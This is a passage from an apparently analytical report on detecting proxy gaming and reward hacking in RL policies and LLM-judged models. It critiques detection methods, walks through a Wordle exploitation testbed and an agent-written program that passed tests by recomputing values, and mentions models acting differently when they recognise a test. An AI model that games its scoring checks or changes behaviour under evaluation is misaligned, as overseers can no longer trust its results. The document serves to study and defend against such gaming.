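Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) turn this comparison into a formula in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. They apply it mainly to language models that train on scores from another model, the judge. Some judges prefer answers with headings and bullet points, so a model can raise its score through formatting alone.

1. Record the judge's score for an answer.
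2. Create five versions with different formatting but the same content and nearly the same length, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. The average fall in score is Δ_format.
3. Create five versions with the same formatting but reworded or condensed content. The average fall in score is Δ_content.
4. Check automatically that every version still means the same as the original.
5. Calculate the share of the total fall that comes from formatting:

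G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε)

6. Flag the answer if G is above 0.6.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The researchers chose the threshold using answers that people had labelled as exploiting or honest. For an answer that scores 8.0, with reformatted versions averaging 6.5 and reworded versions averaging 7.5, Δ_format is 1.5, Δ_content is 0.5 and G is 0.75, so the test flags the answer.

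For a reinforcement learning policy in a simulator, the exploitable features could be physics settings, environment boundaries or observation noise. The other set of perturbations would change features relevant to the goal.

G is a ratio, so it does not reflect the size of the effect. Falls of 0.03 and 0.01 give the same 0.75 as falls of 1.5 and 0.5. The fourth step makes this problem worse, because rewording that preserves the meaning should hardly change a good judge's score. Δ_content will therefore be close to zero even for an excellent answer, and a slight sensitivity to formatting can then push G above the threshold.

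G can also fall outside its stated range of 0 to 1. In Akter and colleagues' example of format exploitation, Δ_format is 0.31 and Δ_content is −0.12, so the reworded versions scored higher than the original. G is then 0.31/0.19, or about 1.6, and can't be interpreted as a share.

They also offer a proof that a high G implies a gap between the judge's score and the true quality, but the proof doesn't allow for a judge that underrates plain text. Suppose people would rate an answer 0.9 with or without bullet points. The judge rates it 0.8 with them, 0.5 without them and 0.7 after rewording. G is again 0.75, but the judge has rated the flagged answer too low, not too high.

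### What the published results measure

On 1,200 answers labelled by people, the reported F1 score is 0.734 for a combination of three detectors: the stress test, a check of the model's reasoning, and correlation tracking, which raises an alarm when the judge's scores stop agreeing with human ratings. The reported score for correlation tracking is 0.694. Removing the stress test from the combination gives the same F1 score, with the same precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of exploits found). The four-point difference therefore seems to measure what the stress test adds to the other two detectors, not how well it works alone.

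When used alone, the stress test detects some kinds of exploit more often than others. The table gives the share of each kind that the stress test and correlation tracking detected when used separately.

| Kind of exploit | Stress test | Correlation tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 76.4% | 48.2% |
| Confident false statements | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Agreeing with whatever the user believes | 11.7% | 67.1% |
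| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% |

Reformatting does not expose an invented citation, because it looks equally convincing in a paragraph and in a bulleted list. Correlation tracking detects most such exploits, but it needs human ratings, which here represent the true objective. An auditor without those ratings would have to rely on the first column.

For reinforcement learning, Akter and colleagues report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for the Evaluator Stress Test on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from 15 environments. But the same three researchers had published identical figures, category by category, in July 2025, before the stress test appeared. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports them for a combination of six detectors, none of which uses perturbations.

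Two of the six detectors compare the proxy reward with the true objective. One checks for unusual ratios between them, and the other for a falling correlation. The remaining four check for anomalies in the rewards, unusual sequences of actions, extreme scores and tampering with the reward code. Removing either of the first two lowered the F1 score from 0.800 to about 0.76, while removing any one of the others left it at 0.787 or higher.

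The 2026 paper's appendix describes the same six detectors and gives no separate result for perturbations in reinforcement learning. The 78.4% and 81.7% figures are therefore not evidence that perturbing a simulator exposes policies that exploit a proxy. They are also a poor guide to what an outsider could achieve, because the most useful detectors required the true score for every episode. Even with that score, the precision would change if exploitation occurred in more or less than 21.3% of episodes, its rate in this sample.

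### A matched control in Wordle

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) tested whether alarms of this kind can distinguish exploitation from other changes in a policy. A small language model has six turns to guess a hidden word from a list of 156. Feedback after each guess marks letters as green (in the right place), yellow (elsewhere in the word) or grey (absent). The true score gives more credit for faster solutions. The proxy score averages points over the turns and gives more points for yellow letters than for green ones.

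This proxy is obviously flawed, but it looked reasonable before training. A competent policy scored 1.72 times as much on it as random guessing, and the proxy's correlation with the true score was 0.67. Seven attempts to produce an exploiting policy by ordinary reinforcement learning failed. In one, the policy began to drag out its games but was solving them quickly again by the end of training. The experimenter then built exploiting policies by training the model to imitate a script that collected yellow letters in the early turns and only later tried to solve the puzzle.

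The table compares one of these with three other policies on the same 200 hidden words.

| Policy | Share of games solved | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.530 | 0.245 | 0.390 |
| Ordinary policy that produced the logs | 0.580 | 0.256 | 0.396 |
| Exploiting policy | 0.645 | 0.207 | 0.527 |
| Matched benign control | 0.690 | 0.347 | 0.425 |

The exploiting policy solved more games than the starting policy but took longer to do so. An owner who looked only at the share of games solved would have counted the exploiting policy as an improvement.

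However, the true score fell by only 0.038. If the difference between the two policies had a standard deviation of 0.3 from word to word, the standard error over 200 words would be about 0.021, so the fall would be less than two standard errors. The experimenter reports a rerun, but it used the same recipe and gave exactly the same losses and results, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

The experiment then examined what an auditor could learn from 2,000 games logged by the ordinary policy, without running the new one. Each game gets a weight, equal to the new policy's probability of making the same guesses divided by the logging policy's probability of making them. If the new policy is three times as likely to make each of five guesses, the weight is 3⁵ = 243. The effective sample size, as a fraction of n logged games, is

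ESS = (sum of weights)² / (n × sum of squared weights)

If 1,999 games have a weight of 1 and one game has a weight of 243, the ESS is 0.04. The experimenter set an alarm for values below 0.05, where the log contains too little information about the new policy. The experimenter also measured the share of the new policy's guesses that the logging policy would almost never make except through random exploration.

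| New policy | True score compared with starting policy | ESS | Share of rare guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly changed | About the same | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Degraded | Lower | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Improved | Much higher | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Exploiting | Lower | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Rejected candidate | About the same | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The ESS alarm went off for the improved policy, whose true score was more than twice the starting policy's, but not for the degraded one. The alarm measures how far a policy has moved from the logged behaviour, and a policy can move far from it by improving.

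The share of rare guesses looks more promising, and the experimenter suggests using it to decide which policies to test first. But unusual behaviour alone doesn't imply a loss in the true score. The policy in the last row had as high a share of rare guesses as the degraded policy. It was initially taken for an exploiter, but two repetitions of its recipe showed almost no change in the true score.

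A fair test of an exploitation alarm needs a benign policy that has moved about as far from the logging policy as the exploiting one has. The experimenter made one by making the slightly changed policy's guesses less random until the variance of its weights was 0.84 times the exploiting policy's. This control solved more games than the logging policy and had a higher true score. The experimenter could not make a matching control for two cruder exploiting policies, because changing the randomness enough to match them ruined the control's play.

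The experimenter calculated six diagnostics, including ESS and the share of weight carried by the top 1% of games, on 20 subsets of the log. Three of them perfectly separated the exploiting policy from the control. But with only one policy of each kind, any difference between the two can separate them, even one unrelated to exploitation. The experimenter had therefore also required each diagnostic's absolute correlation with the estimated gap between the proxy and true scores to exceed its absolute correlation with the variance of the weights by at least 0.15.

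None of the six diagnostics passed. ESS came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 with the gap and 0.35 with the variance, but it needed 0.50 with the gap to pass. An alarm from any of these diagnostics is therefore evidence of change, and the auditor still has to measure the true score to find out whether the change is harmful. The result doesn't rule out a log-based diagnostic that is specific to exploitation, because each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.2 with 20 subsets, and the estimated gap relied on weights that the ESS alarm had already marked as unreliable.

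### Hedging in a learned market

When a policy might be exploiting errors in a simulator, a rule too simple to exploit them can serve as the control, such as selling evenly in the trade simulator.

*Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2025) studies this problem with options, which traders use to hedge, or offset, other risks. The prices of related options have to satisfy certain inequalities, since otherwise anyone could make money without risk. Suppose options to buy a share at 90, 100 and 110 cost 14, 9 and 3. A trader who buys one at 90 and one at 110 and sells two at 100 receives 18 and pays 17, for a profit of 1, and the position can't lose money when the options expire. A real market would quickly correct such prices, but a simulator may keep producing them.

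Zhang first built a price generator that always satisfies the inequalities, then trained a neural network to imitate it. Training minimised the average prediction error and did not enforce the inequalities, so some of the network's predictions broke them. The trading policies learned only inside this network. To measure how much a policy gained from impossible prices, Zhang replaced each prediction with the closest set of permitted prices and recalculated the profit from the same action:

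reward = reward at corrected prices + ghost arbitrage

If a trade earns 0.05 at the predicted prices and 0.01 at the corrected ones, the 0.04 difference is ghost arbitrage, a profit that exists only because the simulator is wrong.

The correction removes only the part of the error that breaks the inequalities. A simulator that always predicts falling volatility could satisfy them all and still be wrong, and a policy could profit from that error without any ghost arbitrage. A low figure therefore doesn't show that the policy will work in a real market.

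Zhang proves that, under certain assumptions, training pushes a policy towards ghost arbitrage when simple strategies already earn nearly as much as permitted prices allow. In the experiments, the simplest comparison, a policy that never trades, had an average profit of about 0.019 per step. Its Graceful Failure Index, which measures how much violations of the pricing rules increase under shocks, was almost zero. The learned policies, which Zhang trained or selected using penalties for such violations, had average profits of zero or less, and their index was typically 1.6 or higher.

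The never-trading policy makes no decisions, so its profit of 0.019 must come from something else in the set-up. An auditor should subtract this amount before crediting any trading policy with skill. For example, suppose a trading policy earns 0.030 in the flawed simulator and 0.010 at corrected prices, while the never-trading policy earns 0.019 in both. An auditor who looked only at the trading policy would see a profit in both cases and miss that it went from earning 0.011 more than the never-trading policy to earning 0.009 less.

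Zhang reports that learned policies with higher profits also tended to break the pricing rules more, which is consistent with ghost arbitrage. But on average, the learned policies made less profit than not trading. This is better evidence that the penalties failed to produce good policies than that the policies successfully exploited the simulator.

### Choosing and confirming stress conditions

An auditor who tries many stress conditions can mistake chance for a real effect, just as a firm can when it picks the best of 50 strategies that have no skill. Suppose the auditor compares the suspect with the control in 30 independent scenarios, and the measured difference in each has a standard error of one percentage point. Even if the true difference is always zero, the suspect will appear about two points worse than the control, on average, in its worst-looking scenario.

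In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) divide the tasks into a discovery set and a confirmation set, keeping repeated runs of the same task together. On the discovery set, they search for a rule that makes the better system lose its advantage by giving more weight to certain kinds of task, such as those with long instructions or many required tools. The rule may use only features known before a run starts. They then freeze the rule and compare the systems again on the confirmation set.

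They applied this to language-model agents on 80 customer-service tasks, 40 in the discovery set and 40 in the confirmation set, and ran each way of organising the agent twice per task. With one model, adding a planning step and a verifier raised the success rate on the discovery set by 3.75 percentage points, which is only three more successes in 80 runs. On the confirmation set, the difference was zero. Small changes to the discovery data also produced different stress rules. With a second model, they again found no confirmed benefit or stable rule.

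A failure to confirm doesn't show that two systems are equally good. When Xu and colleagues planted a real weakness in simulated data with 200 independent tasks, the procedure found and confirmed it in 64.6% of trials. With only 40 confirmation tasks, it had little chance of detecting an effect of practical size.

The rejected Wordle policy shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Its true score fell by 0.051 in the evaluation that first identified it as exploiting, but the two repetitions gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002. The Evaluator Stress Test did better. Akter and colleagues kept the threshold fixed and tried three kinds of perturbation they had not used to choose it, including reordering sentences, and the F1 score of the three-detector combination fell only from 0.734 to 0.709.

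For the portfolio, the auditor should assign each crisis entirely to one set or the other, because days from the same crisis resemble each other. If the auditor chooses a stress condition by replaying 2008, rerunning 2008 with different random seeds can reduce the noise in that result, but the auditor needs a different crisis to test whether the weakness extends beyond 2008.

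## When a policy is trained or selected to pass the checks

The error rates calculated so far assume that nobody used the check while building the policy. Developers often do. A firm that expects an audit for drawdowns above 10% can add a drawdown penalty to the reward, or train many policies and submit one that stayed within 10%. The submitted policy will probably pass, but the pass may mean less than the auditor thinks. The argument for this has three premises:

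1. A check is itself a proxy for some property that the owner cares about.
2. Optimising a policy against the check, or choosing it because it passed, makes a pass more likely by more than it makes the property more likely.
3. A pass therefore provides weaker evidence of the property.

Whether a check is a proxy depends on what the owner wants from it. If the owner just wants no more than 50% in equities, a complete log of holdings measures that directly, and a policy trained never to exceed the cap does what the owner wants. If the cap is meant to limit losses in a crash, it is a proxy, because a policy can stay under the cap and take the same risk through options. A drawdown threshold is nearly always a proxy, because it measures past losses when the owner is worried about future ones.

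The second premise holds only if a policy can pass without having the property. In the investment-mandate study, for example, a policy that ignored the market state could pass only when the limits for different states overlapped.

The third premise follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all policies are sound, and 90% of sound policies and 10% of exploiting ones pass a check. A policy that passes then has a 90% probability of being sound. If developers train on the check until 99% of sound policies and 60% of exploiting ones pass, that probability falls to 62%. Failing the check becomes stronger evidence of exploitation, because the probability that a failing policy is sound drops from 10% to about 2%.

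Training can improve policies even as it makes a pass weaker evidence that a policy is sound. If the same training also raised the share of sound policies from 50% to 80%, a policy that passed would have an 87% probability of being sound, almost as high as before. Most of that confidence would come from the training, since the pass would raise the probability only from 80% to 87%.

### Training, selecting and knowing

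Training on a check can produce new ways of passing it, because the policy is adjusted after each result. Selection only chooses among existing policies, so its effect is limited by how many there are and how much they differ.

A frozen portfolio policy that receives only prices and holdings does not change when its developers learn about a check. The developers may still drop a design because they expect it to fail, which is a form of selection that leaves no record of rejected candidates. Some language models also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025).

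### An investor with a value-at-risk limit

Economists have worked out exactly what an optimiser does with one common check. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with a chosen probability α over a chosen period. If W₀ is the starting wealth and W the final wealth, then

P(W₀ − W ≤ VaR) = 1 − α

For the imagined portfolio policy, with α = 1% and a one-day period, VaR is the 1.47% daily loss limit. A VaR limit requires final wealth to be at or above a floor with a probability of at least 1 − α. It doesn't restrict how far wealth can fall below the floor in the remaining cases.

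Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), derived the best strategy for an investor who must meet such a limit at a fixed date. The investor can trade continuously and insure against any state of the market. Let ξ be today's price of one dollar paid in a given state, divided by that state's probability. It is highest in the worst states. The optimal final wealth is

- I(yξ) in good states, where ξ is low
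- exactly the floor in intermediate states
- I(yξ) in the worst states, whose total probability is exactly α

Here I is a decreasing function that depends on the investor's attitude to risk, and y is a number that makes the plan affordable. The investor leaves the worst states uninsured because they are the most expensive to insure. Insuring the intermediate states costs money, which raises y and so lowers wealth in the uninsured states. When the limit has any effect, the investor therefore loses more in the worst states than they would without it.

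For example, an investor starts with 100 and maximises the average logarithm of wealth after one year, with no interest on cash. Without a limit, the investor does best by spending on each state a share of the budget equal to that state's probability. For instance, spending 5 on the crash state at a price of 0.10 pays 50 in a crash. The VaR limit requires final wealth of at least 90 with a probability of 95%.

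| | Normal (90%) | Slump (5%) | Crash (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price today of 1 paid in this state | 0.8375 | 0.0625 | 0.10 |
| Wealth without a limit | 107.5 | 80 | 50 |
| Wealth with the VaR limit | 106.8 | 90 | 49.7 |
| Wealth with an expected-loss limit | 105.5 | 90 | 60 |
| Wealth with a floor of 90 in every state | 101.9 | 90 | 90 |

The VaR limit allows wealth to fall below the floor in one bad state. Raising wealth in the slump from 80 to 90 costs 0.625, while raising it in the crash from 50 to 90 would cost 4, so the investor insures only the slump. The probability of ending below 90 halves, from 10% to 5%, but the crash becomes slightly worse.

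The deterioration is about as small in the published examples, where the limit made the shortfall below the floor in the worst states, valued at market prices, 1–10% larger. The limit's main weakness is therefore that it does almost nothing to prevent the worst losses, although it also increases them slightly.

The strategy also changes before the final date. If the market has fallen but the investor could still reach the floor, they may hold more equities than they would without the limit. An auditor with daily holdings data could look for this pattern. An investor with an ordinary fixed mix also buys equities after a fall, but only to restore their usual share.

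### Recalculating the limit

These results assume a limit that applies on one date. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* argues that the results come from models that are either static or inconsistent over time. If the firm recalculates VaR as the portfolio changes, as is common practice, the trader always takes less risk than without the limit. Basak and Shapiro, by contrast, report that many of their results extend qualitatively to a limit applied repeatedly. The disagreement matters for audits because a threshold applied only at year-end leaves more room for risk during the year than one applied daily.

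Sudden price jumps complicate both accounts. According to *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, an investor who allows for jumps moves closer to insuring every state, which eases the problem, but one who overlooks or underestimates jumps fails to meet the VaR limit.

Daily recalculation doesn't help with the policy that sells crash insurance. The chance of a crash on any one day is 0.04%, below the 1% that VaR leaves out. Even someone who knew that probability exactly would calculate a 1% VaR that shows no loss.

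### Limits on expected tail loss

To fix this, Basak and Shapiro limit the size of losses as well as their probability. They cap the average shortfall below the floor, weighting each state by its market price. With the cap of 3 used in the table, the investor still insures fully against the slump but now also insures partly against the crash, so wealth in the crash is 60 instead of 49.7.

In their calculations, the shortfall in the worst states under a VaR limit was between about 1 and 16 times the shortfall under an expected-loss limit. For an investor with logarithmic preferences, a three-month horizon, a VaR probability of 5% and a loss cap of 1% of initial wealth, the shortfall was almost twice as large under the VaR limit. The largest ratios came from longer horizons and tighter loss caps. The thesis *Portfolio management with dynamic risk limits* finds that recalculated expected-loss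 limits also reduce risk more than recalculated VaR limits.

Banks more often use expected shortfall, which doesn't weight losses by market prices. Because it averages over the worst few percent of cases, a rare enough disaster can still fit within it. If the imagined policy's returns are normally distributed, its average loss on the worst 1% of days is about 1.69%, so an owner might set the limit there. For the policy that sells crash insurance, the worst 1% of days consists of the 0.04% with a 40% loss and another 0.96% with a gain of 0.05%. The average loss is

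(0.04 × 40% − 0.96 × 0.05%) / 1 = 1.55%

The policy passes even when every probability is known exactly. Weighting losses by the market price of insuring against them would probably count the crash more heavily, but this requires prices for insurance against very rare events.

In practice, someone also has to estimate the tail loss, and a log without a crash contains no tail losses to estimate it from. A policy can learn to exploit errors in that estimate. In the trade simulator, the strongest penalty on tail losses led to the greatest reliance on a bug.

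### Choosing among many candidates

Selection can produce a misleading pass even if no candidate exploits anything. Suppose a check passes worthless policies by luck 5% of the time, and a firm tests 20 of them independently. The probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The effect is stronger for checks that worthless policies pass easily. A policy with no edge stays within the 10% drawdown threshold in about 37% of years. If a firm tests 20 such policies with unrelated returns, about seven will pass on average, and the firm will have at least one to submit more than 99.9% of the time.

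Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a firm's training method works. If it works, every candidate is sound and passes 90% of the time. If it doesn't, every candidate is worthless and passes 5% of the time. If the firm made only one candidate and it passed, the probability that the method works is 95%. If the firm made 20 and submitted one that passed, the probability is 61%. The submitted policy's log is the same in both cases, so the auditor needs to know how many candidates the firm tested.

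The number of candidates tested matters less when each candidate's soundness is independent of the others'. If each has a 5% chance of being sound, a randomly chosen candidate that passed has a 49% chance of being sound, whether the firm tested one or 20. The firm's mistake would then be ignoring how rare sound candidates are. Twenty near-copies of one policy will mostly pass or fail together, so the chance that at least one passes by luck is closer to 5% than to 64%.

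An auditor who knows how many candidates were tried can make the check stricter. If each of 20 worthless candidates has a 0.25% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is again about 5%. Alternatively, the auditor can keep the original 5% check and retest only the submitted policy on new data. The chance that a worthless policy passes the first check is then 64%, and the chance that it also passes the retest is 5%, so it passes both about 3% of the time.

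Retesting catches policies that passed by luck, but not those that exploit a persistent loophole. The policy that sells crash insurance would usually pass a retest, as would the unskilled fund managers described earlier.

### JPMorgan's risk limits in 2012

Developers can also change the check instead of the policy. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a well-documented human example in which the bank's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012.

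In January 2012, the office exceeded its VaR limit and caused the whole bank to exceed its limit too. At the end of the month, the bank adopted a new VaR model for the office, which halved the office's reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, although the portfolio had not become safer, and the traders kept adding to it. In May, the bank withdrew the new model as inaccurate and restored the old one.

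Other checks kept detecting problems. From January to April, the office exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times, but the bank did not act on these breaches in time.

A firm may have good reasons to replace a risk model, and a lower risk estimate doesn't prove that the new model is wrong. An auditor can guard against convenient replacements by requiring the firm to report both measures for a period and by recounting past breaches under each. If the breaches disappear under the new measure, the firm should have to explain why before switching.

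### Held-out checks and sealed data

A held-out check is one the developer has not used for training or selection. Its original error rates apply the first time it is used. After that, every result the developer receives can influence the next candidate, so the check gradually becomes part of the selection process.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, calculate how much harm comes from reusing audit data. Their learner gains reward equal to any fall in its error on sealed audit data and loses reward equal to any rise. The rewards therefore add up to the starting error minus the final error, regardless of the number of steps. If the system rewarded improvements without penalizing setbacks, a learner could accumulate reward indefinitely by repeatedly getting worse and then better. In their experiments, that version overstated real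 progress in all 20 runs.

With a finite sample of audit data, the measured improvement can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between measured and true error for any model the learner could reach. For N models fixed in advance, n independent audit cases and errors between 0 and R, Δ is at most

R × √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

except with probability δ. For a check that measures the share of 1,000 cases a policy fails, R is 1. With δ = 5%, the bounds are as follows.

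| Candidates | Bound on the gap Δ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 percentage points |
| 20 | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 19.1 |

The bound grows slowly with N because it depends on the logarithm of N, but feedback can increase N quickly. If a developer receives 100 pass-or-fail answers and uses each one to choose the next design, the process could end at any of 2¹⁰⁰ policies, the case shown in the last row. Detailed scores carry more information than pass-or-fail answers, so they allow even more possible policies.

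Mittal and Gupta tested this with a search that repeatedly received exact scores. The measured improvement exceeded the true one by 3.24, about twice the supposed maximum of 1.64, and the excess was above that maximum in all 20 runs. It stayed below the maximum when they rounded the scores, drew a fresh subsample for each answer, released a score only once, or used a "ladder", which reports a new score only if it clearly improves on the best so far. The harm was more obvious when they trained directly on the audit data. With 24 audit cases, the model seemed to improve by 2.39 while its error on fresh data rose by 1.50.

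The guarantee covers only performance on the kind of data in the sealed set. If that set consists of market years without a crash, a policy that sells crash insurance can genuinely improve its performance on the set and still be dangerous. Independent audit cases are also scarce for a portfolio, because days from the same market episode are related.

### Unannounced thresholds

An auditor can keep a threshold secret so that developers can't aim just inside it. Basak and Shapiro's investor ends exactly at the floor in many states, which is possible only because the investor knows the floor. But secrecy becomes less effective with repeated use, because each pass or fail narrows the range in which the threshold can lie.

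The auditor can keep a threshold secret and still fix the rule in advance by depositing the threshold with a third party before the test and publishing it afterwards. Secrecy is unsuitable for hard limits, because the owner wants the policy to obey them. The auditor can announce those limits but keep the dates and market conditions of the test secret.

### Turning each gap into a new check

When an auditor discovers that a policy can pass the checks without having the intended property, the obvious response is to add a check for that gap. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel et al., 2026) describes Jitskit, a system that does this. Its language-model agents write key-value stores, which are databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. One agent regularly inspects the code for exploits and adds a test for each one it finds.

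In an early run, the program's speed jumped about sixfold after about 12 attempts without progress. The test values followed a formula, and the program was recomputing them instead of storing them. It passed every correctness check because the values it returned were right. A person found the problem only because the improvement looked too large. The fix was to add hidden random information to the values, which a program can return only if it has stored it.

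Some gaps are legitimate features. Another program ran faster because the keys in its test data were closely spaced whole numbers. The researchers recommend scrambling the keys in a way the agent can't predict, unless real users will also have such keys. If they will, the specification should include this property, and the shortcut becomes an acceptable specialisation. Deciding which case applies requires knowing how people will use the system, which can't be learned from the test results.

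For each of 18 specifications, Jitskit's final programs passed all the original and added tests and ran faster than the best existing alternative. But Liu and colleagues found that each new pressure to optimise revealed another missing rule. A series of inspections that finds nothing new puts an upper bound on how often such inspections would find a gap, and the bound holds only for the same kind of policy under the same pressure.

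Key-value stores are also an unusually favourable case, because a program can verify directly whether a request returned the last value saved. The auditor of a portfolio policy has no similar test for whether the fund will be able to pay pensions due in twenty years, but can still add a check for options after discovering that the equity cap missed them. If the developers then train on the new check, the auditor needs another that they haven't trained on.

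## Combining the checks into an auditable verdict

After running several checks, an auditor has to combine the results into a verdict, and a firm that stands to lose from the verdict will look for reasons to dispute it. The dispute is easier to settle if a third party can recompute every result and nobody could have adjusted the rules after seeing the log.

### What makes a check auditable

A check is auditable if it meets five conditions:

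1. The operator keeps the raw logs, including any proposals that a shield corrected.
2. A deterministic rule turns the logs into a result, so the same logs always give the same answer.
3. The auditor fixes the threshold and the exposure before seeing the result.
4. Someone independent of the developers can recompute the result.
5. The rulebook states what happens if the policy fails.

Saved files are useful for an audit only if people can find what they need in them. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, had a language model audit 44 records of AI agents building trading strategies. When the files were ordered by stage and linked to one another, the model found all the evidence it was asked to find, and the researchers could replay the decisions in all 44 records. When the same files were in no particular order, the model found 43.2% of the evidence and every replay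 failed. The successful replays reran the tests but reused a model judge's saved opinion, so they confirmed how the system used that opinion but not whether it was right.

The trading audit by Zeng and colleagues shows why auditors need to fix the threshold and how situations are weighted in advance. In a version of the simulated market with no noise in the signal, 11 of 50 policies counted as wrongly inactive because they missed more than 10% of the advantage that trading offered. When the researchers raised the cut-off to 20%, the number fell to one if they weighted every starting position equally, but stayed at 11 if they weighted situations by how often each policy met them. They acknowledge that there is no theoretical reason to prefer either cut-off, so a firm that chose the cut-off and weighting after seeing the results could have reported either 11 failures or one.

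Independence requires more than a separate job title. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which covers banks' models, reviewers also need expertise and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. Even a correct result may achieve nothing if it has no stated consequence, as with JPMorgan's 330 breaches in 2012.

### Fixed rules, learned detectors and model judges

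A learned detector is a classifier trained on examples of exploitation and honest behaviour. A model judge is a language model that takes the evidence as input and outputs an assessment. Both can detect exploitation that a fixed rule can't, but their results are harder to contest.

| Method | Cost | Reach | How a firm can contest a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule check | Very low once the logs exist | Only what the rule covers | Recompute it, or argue that the rule is wrong |
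| Learned detector | Labelled examples, and new ones when policies change | Patterns that resemble the examples, including ones nobody could write as a rule | Challenge its error rates on similar policies |
| Model judge | One or more model calls per case, plus human checks | Requirements that people can describe but a simple rule can't test | Challenge its reasons, or consult another judge |

Mao and colleagues measured how much language-model judges add to fixed checks. They gave coding agents 97 written requests for trading strategies. Fixed checks tested whether each strategy ran and produced output. Two language models then judged whether it followed the request and whether the run records showed that it did, and a third settled disagreements. One agent, Aider, produced 92 strategies that ran, but only 77 passed the full assessment. Ten of the other 15 either failed to meet a requirement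 or could not be verified by the judges as meeting it.

Judges also make mistakes. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, they missed many cases of cheating on real software projects. An auditor can still use judges and detectors to choose which cases to inspect, then base the formal finding on a fixed rule or direct inspection of the evidence.

A learned detector also needs its own audit. The Federal Reserve's definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so it covers a trained detector but not a breach count. It probably also covers a drawdown threshold calculated from an assumed Sharpe ratio, because the calculation rests on a statistical theory of returns.

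### Base rates

How much a flag proves depends on how common exploitation is. Suppose 5% of policies exploit their proxies, and a check has 80% power and a 10% false alarm rate. Of 1,000 policies, 50 exploit and the check flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 that don't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged policy is exploiting is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 40/135 ≈ 30%

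A second check with the same error rates helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that one result doesn't help predict the other among exploiting policies or among honest ones. Both checks then flag 32 exploiting policies and 9.5 honest ones on average.

| Results of two independent checks | Probability of exploitation |
|---|---|
| Both flag the policy | 77% |
| One flags it and the other clears it | 8.6% |
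| Both clear it | 0.26% |

The 5% base rate is an assumption, and auditors rarely have good data on the true rate. After a single flag, the probability of exploitation is 7.5% if one policy in 100 exploits its proxy, and 67% if one in five does.

### Shared causes

Two alarms with the same cause provide less evidence than two independent ones. Suppose a market crash occurs in one year out of twenty and sets off both the loss-limit and drawdown alarms for every policy. Over many years, each check still has 80% power and a 10% false alarm rate. But half of each check's false alarms now come from crash years, when both alarms go off, so both checks flag a policy that isn't exploiting the proxy 5.3% of the time instead of 1%. The probability that a policy with two flags is exploiting the proxy falls from 77% to 39%.

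The auditor can recover most of the lost information by recording whether there was a crash. Two flags in a year without a crash imply a 92% probability of exploitation, but in a crash year the probability stays at 5% because every policy gets both flags.

Checks can also miss the same policies. Suppose each of two checks detects 80% of exploiting policies, and both miss the same 20% because those policies use a loophole that neither check covers. If false alarms are still independent, a policy that passes both checks has a 1.3% probability of being an exploiting policy, five times the figure in the table.

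The Federal Reserve similarly warns that banks' models can go wrong together if they rely on the same data, methods or assumptions. For a portfolio, a drawdown alarm adds little evidence to a cluster of loss-limit breaches in the same week. A re-run with a suspected loophole closed adds more, because an unlucky year in the market doesn't affect it.

### Reading a pattern of results

The combination of results can narrow down the explanation even when no single result settles it.

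| Pattern | Likeliest explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-limit breaches, and the score falls when a shield enforces the limit | Training treated the limit as a cost worth paying, or the limit is simply expensive | Check how training handled the limit, and put a control through the same change |
| Hard-limit breaches, but the score barely changes when a shield enforces the limit | A coding error, slow adjustment, or a rule missing from training | Compare proposals with executed actions around each breach |
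| Loss-limit breaches and a deep drawdown in the same weeks | A market crash, or a policy that raised its risk | Run the reference through the same weeks |
| No breaches, but a deep drawdown | Bad luck, no real edge, or a simulator loophole that doesn't work in live trading | Compare live prices with simulated ones, and correct any differences |
| No breaches, low drawdown, collapse on tightening | A loophole, a brittle policy, or a valuable permission that the auditor removed | Use a matched control, then retrain under the new rule |
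| No breaches, low drawdown, no response to tightening | A sound policy, an untested loophole, or a rare loss that hasn't happened yet | Inspect the holdings and simulate the rare event |

A policy can collapse when its simulator is tightened even if it never found an obscure bug. *GoAnt* (Zhao and Sha, 2026) reports that signals with strong predictive scores can lose money once each trade incurs the full gap between buying and selling prices. The effect was mild for signals based on daily prices and severe for those based on intraday order books. A policy selected only for prediction could therefore collapse when an auditor adds these costs to a simulator that had omitted them.

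### A verdict on the imagined portfolio

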